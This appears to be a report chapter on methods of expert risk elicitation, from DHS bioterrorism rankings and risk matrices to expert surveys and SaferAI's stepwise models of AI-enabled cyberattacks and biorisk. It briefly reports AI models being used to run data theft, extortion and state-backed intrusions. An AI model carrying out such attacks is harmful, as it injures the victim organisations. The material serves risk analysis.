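DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It said the intelligence analysts who gave the probabilities had considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. It objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists would know which attack would do the most harm, when even the US government could not always predict that. It also reported that a simpler analysis, run alongside the main one, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

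DHS reasonably argues that terrorists don't always find the best plan, but fixed probabilities can mislead even when terrorists plan imperfectly. In the vaccine example, if only half of those who would have used agent A switched to agent B, the expected toll would be 5,550, still well above 3,100. Experts can account for terrorists' aims under present defences, but they would have to give new judgments for each new defence. The simpler analysis also left 20% to 25% of the priorities unconfirmed.

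The committee also criticized the assessment's precision, since its models of how disease spreads required numbers that nobody had measured, even for anthrax. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical errors that had corrupted results. DHS admitted to one error but maintained that it had not affected the results.

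Parnell and colleagues proposed three kinds of model for calculating what terrorists would do, instead of asking experts. One treats attackers' and defenders' actions as decisions; in another, attackers see the defences before choosing; and a third uses game theory. DHS responded publicly by promising to adopt all recommendations that were credible, substantiated and actionable. No attack has tested the original ranking's forecasts, so the case against it is based on its logic.

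### Error ranges that were too narrow

Experts can also misjudge rare events when nobody is trying to outwit them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of nuclear accidents. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a leak, and traces the possible outcomes depending on which safety systems work.

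The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error ranges were much too narrow. There was little data, and it was hard to estimate how operators would behave or how one cause might disable several safety systems at once. In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

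The Three Mile Island accident does not prove that the estimate was wrong. US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so the chance of at least one core melt was about 2% at the study's central estimate and 12% at its upper bound. They have since run for more than 4,000 further reactor-years without another core melt. Over the whole period, the central estimate implies about a 20% chance of at least one, so the full record is much weaker evidence against the estimate. But regulators improved training and control rooms because of the accident, so the later years are not a fair test of a 1975 estimate.

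The study was more successful at ranking the causes of accidents. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break, which regulators had focused on most. Both were central to the later accident at Three Mile Island. Breaking a threat into steps can therefore help a ministry decide which step to work on, even if the overall probability is very uncertain.

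Physicists' measurements provide stronger evidence of overconfidence. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past estimates of physical constants with later, more accurate values and found that the error ranges tended to be too narrow. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so the estimate was off by about four times its stated uncertainty.

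The physicists had allowed for errors they could see, such as differences between repeated readings, but not enough for faults in the equipment or theory that affected every reading in the same way. Henrion and Fischhoff looked at many estimates, so bad luck with one rare event can't explain the pattern. Nor can the possibility that a warning prevented the predicted event, since no warning could change the speed of light. If physicists give ranges that are too narrow for things they measure, a panel guessing at the number of would-be bioterrorists should expect to do the same.

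### Two decades of political forecasts

Large numbers of forecasts can also show whether experts misuse extreme probabilities. From the 1980s to 2003, Philip Tetlock collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He usually asked them for the probability of each of three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, growing more slowly or continuing as before. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

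As a group, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain failed to happen. Experts who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, particularly on long-range questions in their own field.

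A forecast that gave an event a 20% chance isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen. But events that experts call impossible should almost never happen, so a rate of 15% over so many forecasts shows that these experts were too sure in ruling things out. The Lugar panel made the opposite error and expected too many new nuclear states, so a ministry can't correct its panels simply by lowering every estimate.

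Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their failed forecasts. Some argued that the event had almost happened, others that it would still happen later, and others that overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it. Any of these arguments can be true, but experts used them mostly when they had been wrong, and seldom asked whether their correct forecasts had been lucky. Organisers can guard against this by having each expert write down in advance what would count as a near miss or as successful prevention.

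### Scores that put the smaller risk first

Even accurate estimates can produce a bad ranking if the organisers convert them into coarse scores. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

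Suppose a yearly chance of 1% to 10% scores 2 and a chance of 10% to 100% scores 3. Losses of $1 billion to $10 billion score 3, and losses of $10 billion to $100 billion score 4. The ministry multiplies the two scores.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 11% (scores 3) | 9% (scores 2) |
| Loss if it happens | $1.1 billion (scores 3) | $90 billion (scores 4) |
| Matrix score | 9 | 8 |
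| Expected loss per year | $121 million | $8.1 billion |

Threat A ranks first, although Threat B's expected loss is 67 times higher. Changing the scores would not solve the problem, because the two threats' cells in the grid cover the same range of expected losses. Threat A's cell runs from $100 million (10% of $1 billion) to $10 billion (100% of $10 billion), and Threat B's runs from $100 million (1% of $10 billion) to $10 billion (10% of $100 billion). Whichever cell the ministry ranks higher, some pairs of threats will be in the wrong order.

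Cox also showed that matrices work especially poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the lowest likelihood band is "under 1%". An engineered pandemic with a 0.9% chance would get the same likelihood score as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. If the ministry wants every threat it marks red to have a higher expected loss than every threat it marks green, it can't mark any cell in that band red, however severe the harm, because the band includes chances very close to zero and each cell therefore includes expected losses very close to zero.

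Ranking threats on a grid of likelihood and severity can be worse than choosing at random when the most harmful threats are also the least likely, as they often are in AI misuse. Suppose a two-by-two grid divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 billion. A threat with a 40% chance of costing $35 billion is low on both scales, and its expected loss is $14 billion. A threat with a 10% chance of costing $65 billion is high on one scale, so it ranks first, even though its expected loss is only $6.5 billion. In one of Cox's examples, where likelihood falls steadily as severity rises, the grid gets every such comparison wrong.

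The simplest remedy is to ask experts for probabilities and losses and calculate the expected loss directly. If a ministry has to use scores, it can make the top of every band ten times the bottom and add the probability and loss scores instead of multiplying them. Threats A and B would then tie at 6. The ranking could still be wrong, but a threat could no longer rank above another whose expected loss was more than ten times as large.

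## Exercises in which experts rate AI threats directly

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published a ranking of 24 AI risks, including three kinds of misuse, based on the judgments of 272 experts. The experts gave probabilities for several levels of harm, which avoids some of the faults of risk matrices. But they judged each threat as a whole and did not separately estimate who might attack, what AI would add, or how often attempts would succeed.

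### Who took part and what they answered

To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or governance, or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team emailed 826 people from its own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 of them completed the survey. The remaining participants, about 109, came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Among those who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies.

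Participants said which of the 24 risks they knew about and estimated harm only from those risks. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, 34, and lack of transparency had the most, 163. Many of the "specialists" in a given risk were probably AI policy generalists, since the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no new steps against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they take cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues kept the second scenario vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

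The first round took place in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, participants saw the group's earlier answers, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments, and could revise their estimates. 214 people completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the estimates changed between rounds, so readers can't tell what effect the feedback had. Even if the estimates had changed little, the reason would be unclear, because the later forms were pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which took no effort to keep.

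The analysts gave every expert equal weight and took the mean. They then turned each set of probabilities into a single score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, gives an example in *Severity × Likelihood*: a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm scores 2.55.

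### The results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the probability of catastrophe.

| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
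| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to build AI and cutting corners on safety. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread without anyone intending them to. Deliberate disinformation belongs to a separate category, one of the three for misuse.

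| Misuse category | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 12% | 26.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | 3.44 or lower | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 | 3.44 or lower | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or lower |

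The upper limit for disinformation and fraud is 10% because both ranked outside the top five for severity, and only five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations. The lower limit is 5% because no risk fell below that.

Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the three misuse categories on every measure in the table, and a ministry could reasonably take that as the experts' view. The order of the full list is much less certain.

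### Which differences in the ranking are real

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. If the experts on false information had moved an average of five of their 100 points from "severe" to "catastrophic", that threat would have tied for first.

The confidence intervals show how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not how far those experts might be from the truth. Even if sampling were the only source of error, the study couldn't rank the first four risks by their chance of catastrophe. It does give some evidence that false information should rank below dangerous capabilities. The intervals for these two risks overlap slightly, but the 8.7-point gap between them has an interval of roughly 2 to 15 points if the two groups of raters are treated as independent.

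The ranking also changes with the measure. The experts put the chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% for AI systems pursuing their own goals and about 14% for governance failure. Both figures were higher than the one for false information, yet neither risk made the top five for average severity. A ministry concerned mainly with the worst outcomes should rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe, in which case competitive dynamics would no longer tie for first.

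Different people rated different risks, so even a clear gap between two risks' ratings is hard to interpret. Specialists in weapons may be gloomier than specialists in fraud about all risks, not just their own subject. Saeri and colleagues concede that people may be especially worried about the risks they study, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. An analyst could partly correct for differences between raters by comparing two risks using only the people who rated both. With more than eight risks rated per person, there should be many such people.

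All participants, whatever their expertise, could choose three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks again came first, fewer than ten votes ahead of power centralisation, and disinformation came third. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity.

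Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance may be more noticeable to people outside the field, or that experts care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well. Either explanation should worry a ministry that plans to use only one of the lists, because the list of concerns may partly measure publicity, or the severity scores may leave out something that experts consider important.

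### Threats that share a category or fall into two

The study puts engineered pathogens in the same category as malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, so they have no rank of their own. Because AI-assisted bioweapons also fit under "dangerous capabilities", the same imagined attack could have raised two of the top three scores.

Most of the experts who rated the weapons category may have been thinking about hacking. The supplement prints five comments on this category, which the team chose partly because they reflected common views. All five discuss cyberattacks or digital systems, and only one mentions biology, in passing. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and the study offers no way to divide it between pandemics and cyberattacks.

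Some experts also mixed up the categories. "False information" was supposed to cover accidental errors, but one expert justified a high rating for it by citing the cost of scams in Australia, which belong under fraud. Another wrote about governments using falsehoods to stay in power, which belongs under disinformation.

The list also ranks competitive dynamics alongside risks it can cause. A race between companies, for example, might make a cyberattack more likely. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

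Saeri and colleagues defend the broad categories by arguing that dividing the risks further would have asked too much of the experts, who already had to rate harm in two scenarios, the vulnerability of 14 industries, and the vulnerability and responsibility of several kinds of organisation. That is a fair reason for a survey of all AI risks, but a ministry concerned with misuse could drop most of those questions and ask about pathogens and malware separately.

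### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. An outcome could count as a catastrophe in any of ten ways, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech says that experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

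Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, or a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not match and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The financial threshold is low enough to include events that few people would call catastrophic. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole were better off.

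It is also unclear whether the $100 billion had to come from one event. The question was about harm "over the next 5 years", and some experts who commented on fraud and cyberattacks used a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five). They concluded that AI-related fraud and hacking had already passed it. On that reading, a catastrophe is almost certain, whereas an expert who imagined one enormous fraud might have put the chance near zero.

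The published averages could arise if just a few experts added up losses over five years instead of imagining a single event. If one expert in five did this and gave a catastrophe 100%, while the other four gave a single event 1%, the mean would be 20.8%, almost exactly the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. This example doesn't show that experts did so, but anyone using the figure as the chance of a single disaster should check the individual answers first.

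The team had already noticed part of the problem in a trial with six experts. The financial threshold for catastrophe was then $10 billion, and participants said it was too low. Estimates of current annual damage from some risks already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. One participant asked where to put such a loss. Saeri and colleagues say that a sixth level would have made the task harder without adding much precision, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

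The survey also did not ask how much of the harm AI adds. Criminals, for example, would still steal billions without it. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an online announcement of the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of AI alone. If they would change little, he suggested, experts may simply associate AI with dangers that existed anyway.

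### How five boxes can pull answers towards 20%

The layout of the form may also have affected the answers. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that the probabilities people give depend on how an organiser divides up the possible outcomes. They proposed that people start with the same probability for every listed outcome and then adjust too little towards what they believe.

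Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance of more than 200 ransomware attacks on hospitals next year, but she fills in a form by starting with equal probabilities for every box and moving only halfway to her real view. If the form has three boxes (under 100, 100 to 200, and over 200), she gives the top box about 37%, which is halfway between 33% and 40%. If it has four (under 200, 200 to 300, 300 to 400, and over 400), the three boxes above 200 start at a combined 75%, and she gives them a total of about 58%, even though her belief is the same.

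Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies, covering separate events and continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed some. The finding resembles an older one about lists of reasons why a car won't start. When researchers left several causes off the list, people did not move enough of their probability to "all other problems".

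With five levels of harm, equal probabilities would put 20% on catastrophe. The table shows what experts would report if they moved only part of the way from 20% to their real view.

| What the expert believes | Answer after moving half of the way | Answer after moving three quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

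A bias of this size would make the lower figures in the study almost meaningless. Experts who moved three quarters of the way would give every risk at least 5%, even if they thought a catastrophe was impossible. Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. Such a bias would produce this result, but so would sincere worry about all 24 risks.

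The bias can't explain the highest figures so easily, because a pull towards 20% would not lift an average above 20%. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks must have another source, such as real worry or confusion about the threshold. The bias could most affect the count of 18 risks above 10%. If experts started at 20% and moved three quarters of the way to their own estimate, a risk they really put at 6.7% would appear at 10%.

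The study does not test for this bias. Some participants did move far from equal probabilities. One gave negligible and minor harm from disinformation only 0.1% each. Most were also rating subjects they said they knew, which should reduce the bias. To measure the effect, the organisers could have given half the panel a form that merged the three lowest levels into one. If those experts had put a higher probability on catastrophe, the form would have caused some of the difference.

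Asking only for the chance of catastrophe would not remove the problem, because a form with two boxes, "yes" and "no", might pull answers towards 50%. It would be better to ask the question in several ways and show experts any contradictions in their answers.

### A mean that may hide two camps

Experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes. The confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, with 84 raters, implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. That is larger than the average, so the answers must have been very uneven. For example, if a quarter of the experts had said 71% and the rest 4%, the mean would be 21% and the standard deviation about 29 points, but the median would be only 4%.

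Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone could calculate the medians. Anyone could also recalculate the ranking without the self-nominated experts, if the files identify them, or with less weight on people who claimed expertise in many risks. Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis like this. The team asked no calibration questions, so nobody can use the data to weight the experts by accuracy.

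Some publicity for the study has confused the average probability experts gave with the share of experts who hold a view. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the experts actually gave an average probability of 21.5% that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings*, an interactive page of results, makes a similar mistake. It describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic, but each expert spread points over all five levels.

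Another mistake would be to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. If each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, this would give an 85% chance of at least one. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against such calculations, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so anyone who accepts the study's averages must put the chance of some AI catastrophe by September 2030 at 21.5% or more.

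### How the figures compare with forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. They reply that the definitions differ, because the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while their own experts could count one million deaths or a large financial loss as a catastrophe.

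The two exercises use different definitions, which is a good reason not to treat their figures as contradictory. A disaster that kills two million people or a $100 billion fraud would count in one exercise but not in the other. But nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of people, because no group has answered both questions.

Saeri and colleagues also say that their results broadly agree, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs, so it should be much more likely to be reached. Similar percentages for such different events would be weak support for the study. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since 2% and 20% would count as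 agreeing.

The paper explains that the study recruited experts in the belief that generalist forecasters could not tell 24 technical risks apart. It acknowledges that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated. This reasoning supports the ranking better than the percentages, because experts who overestimate every risk by the same factor still put the risks in the right order.

### What the authors say the figures are for

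Slattery told Burnham that the team was claiming only that experts think these risks are "worth paying attention to now", not that they would definitely happen. The paper likewise describes its averages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. It calls 10% a convenient reference level and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

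Elsewhere the team relies more heavily on the percentages. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. In support, it cites dam safety guidelines, which engineers apply by estimating how likely a particular dam is to fail and how many people would die. A figure that might be three times too high because of the form's layout, and that counts unemployment among software engineers, can't be judged against the same guidelines.

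The results with mitigations need similar care. The experts thought that pragmatic steps would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%, from power centralisation by 39% and from competitive dynamics by 58%. These figures don't show that a ministry would achieve most by starting with competitive dynamics, because the study did not cover the cost or effectiveness of any particular measure. Saeri and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the larger falls reflect easier problems or just higher starting points. One participant noticed that the expected improvement for overreliance was about five points and wondered how much of that was due to a preference for round numbers.

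### A ranking of AI crimes that events have begun to test

The forecasts in the 2025 study run until 2030, so it is too early to score them. More time has passed since 2020, when Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London published a ranking in *AI-enabled future crime*. The paper reports on a two-day workshop where 31 people from universities, the police, government, defence and business considered 20 ways criminals might use or attack AI over the following 15 years.

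The participants sorted the crimes relative to one another on four measures: how much they would harm victims, how much the criminal would gain, how easily criminals could carry them out, and how hard they would be to stop. Sorting prevents people from rating everything as extremely serious, as they can on an ordinary scale. But because the participants did not estimate probabilities, the results show only which crimes worried the group more, not whether any of them was likely.

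| Level of concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Eight crimes, including cyberattacks that use machine learning, attack drones, misuse of military robots and tricking face recognition |
| Low | Six crimes, including fake reviews, forgery, AI-assisted stalking and small burglar robots |

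Workshop participants ranked impersonation highest, and later events have supported that choice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. Criminals have also used language models to write phishing messages, as the participants expected. However, some evidence for both forecasts already existed. In 2019, before the ranking appeared, fraudsters were reported to have used a cloned voice to steal about $240,000 from a British energy company.

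Driverless vehicles are in the top group but have not become a known terrorist weapon. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since the 15 years have not passed and few criminals can get hold of such a vehicle. Still, a government that had budgeted according to the list would have spent money on this threat several years too early.

The workshop put cyberattacks in its medium group, which looks too low. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the model doing most of the work. The first case also fits large-scale blackmail, which the workshop rated highly.

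The list that experts sorted had no separate category for biological weapons or for fake sexual images of real people, which have since become one of the most common harmful uses of image generators. Organisers can reduce such omissions by letting experts add threats privately before the rating begins, and by repeating the exercise when the technology changes.

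## Exercises that estimate each step from AI capability to harm

Organisers can break the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe into separate questions: how many people would try to cause one, how often, how likely they would be to get through each stage, and how much damage a success would do. An analyst then combines the answers. Even sceptics about AI and biological weapons want this kind of analysis. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls existing studies nascent and often speculative, and argues that determining whether AI raises the risk requires a sound model of how the harm would come about and a robust way to test it.

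### Why break a threat into steps

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts are less accurate when they estimate one large quantity, because they have to keep several factors in mind. Splitting the estimate into narrow questions also allows each question to go to people who know the answer. A security tester may know how often intruders get into a hospital's network, and an insurer may know what a week's shutdown costs, but neither can easily estimate the national total.

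An estimate broken into steps is also easier to update. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack hospitals 20 times a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The expected loss is $80 million a year. If a new AI model doubles the success rate, the analyst changes that one number and gets $160 million, without asking anyone about the other three. A critic can also dispute the 2% specifically, which is harder with a single figure for the whole threat.

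Splitting a threat too finely causes its own errors. An expert asked whether state hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she has seen, including routes that an analyst's list would leave out. Experts may also picture a different attack at each step, so the combined estimate describes an attack none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when choosing particular routes would add more error than it removes. In the experiments on group discussion, breaking a problem into parts made estimates of factual quantities modestly more accurate, but nobody has shown the same for estimates about attacks.

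### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

A partial version of this approach still asks for the probability of the catastrophe, but also how that probability would change if AI reached a particular milestone. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first with no conditions and then under 13 scenarios for what AI could do. The institute's summary gives these medians for the experts.

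| Condition | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to the summary, the generalist forecasters' results were similar. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study, it reported that both groups estimated a two- to fivefold increase in risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates the risk of epidemics started by lone attackers, also found similar medians among its six experts and five superforecasters, with high uncertainty.

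Similar medians can hide large disagreements. The people forecasting the Active Site trial also had a median of 0.3% on a nearly identical question, but the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of 200. By comparison, reaching the virology milestone multiplied the median expert's estimate by only five. If the 2025 panel was even roughly as divided, a ministry's estimate could depend more on which experts it asks than on whether AI has reached the milestone.

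The institute later ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The median participant had thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that their median estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But the Active Site forecasters gave their median of 0.3% after the o3 result, and their question was slightly broader. They were a different panel, so the comparison is only rough. The gap may also exist because people overrate a milestone when a question draws attention to it, or decide that a test means less once a machine has passed it. The best way to find out would be to ask the original experts again.

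In the table, AI that passed a written test raised the median estimate slightly more than AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, even though the second would be much closer to causing an epidemic. The small difference may be chance, but the second should probably have raised the estimate much more than the first. Perhaps the experts thought that AI with the virologists' skill would also help trained biologists, who are more dangerous than novices. Separate questions about novices and trained people would have shown whether they thought this.

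In the experts' estimates, safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk. They assumed that the law would require the most capable models to stay closed and be protected against users who try to get around their restrictions, and would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so part of the reduction is in risk that existed without AI. The closed-model assumption fails once anyone can download a model that is capable enough.

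### How SaferAI models a cyberattack

SaferAI, a French non-profit, estimates the whole chain. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, made up of a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using records and past cases.
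4. Choose a benchmark to indicate how much AI could affect each factor.
5. Ask experts, using the IDEA protocol, what each factor would be if AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Run thousands of simulations that draw values from the experts' ranges, to get a range for the total.

The total is the expected loss per year:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

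The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of getting through stage 2 for attackers who have already got through stage 1.

SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. Once experts have linked benchmark scores to the factors, an analyst can look up a new model's estimated risk without another meeting. Trials with real people are better evidence, but each one covers only particular models and soon goes out of date. However, a benchmark may test the wrong skill. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software. Neither tests how well AI can deceive people, which matters a lot in phishing.

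The team also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was due to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a test with one expert and three errors gives little evidence of how often reviewers would miss a subtler mistake.

### A pilot on a single step

Before building whole chains, SaferAI piloted the elicitation on one step. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company succeeds in developing and deploying malware. They told the experts that this chance was 25% without AI, as professional forecasters had estimated. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For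 each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve.

They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The evidence for these figures is thin. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and they had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion. They worked in two groups, whose estimates Lorenz and Fritz later found to differ by an average of 16.6 percentage points. That difference is larger than the five to ten points that AI models of the time had added to the estimated chance.

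The pilot also shows how quickly an indicator can stop being useful. By the end of 2025, the best model solved 82% of Cybench. A ministry could have used that score to move its estimate towards the 40% to 65% range without another workshop, which is the purpose of the method. But once models solve nearly every task, their scores can't rise much further even if they keep getting better at hacking, so the experts have to start again with a harder test.

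### Nine scenarios and one human panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) contains the full models. They cover nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to spying by the most capable states. The team gave only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, to a human panel. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

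The workload helps explain why so few did. The scenario had ten factors and the experts considered five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. IDEA requires four numbers for each estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds, and also write down their reasons. Nine scenarios of that size would require 450 estimates from each expert per round.

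Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five capability levels. Experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of money than about probabilities. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary security specialists.

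In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI drew more attackers towards small businesses but hardly any more towards large ones.

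In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The AI panel suggested that current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The panel often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

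For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose that without AI an attack would most likely cause $1 million in damage, with a range of $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.4 million. If the panel thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.1 million. In the simulation, AI then halves the damage, although the panel's best guess was a 10% increase. Organisers can prevent this by showing panelists the mean their answers imply.

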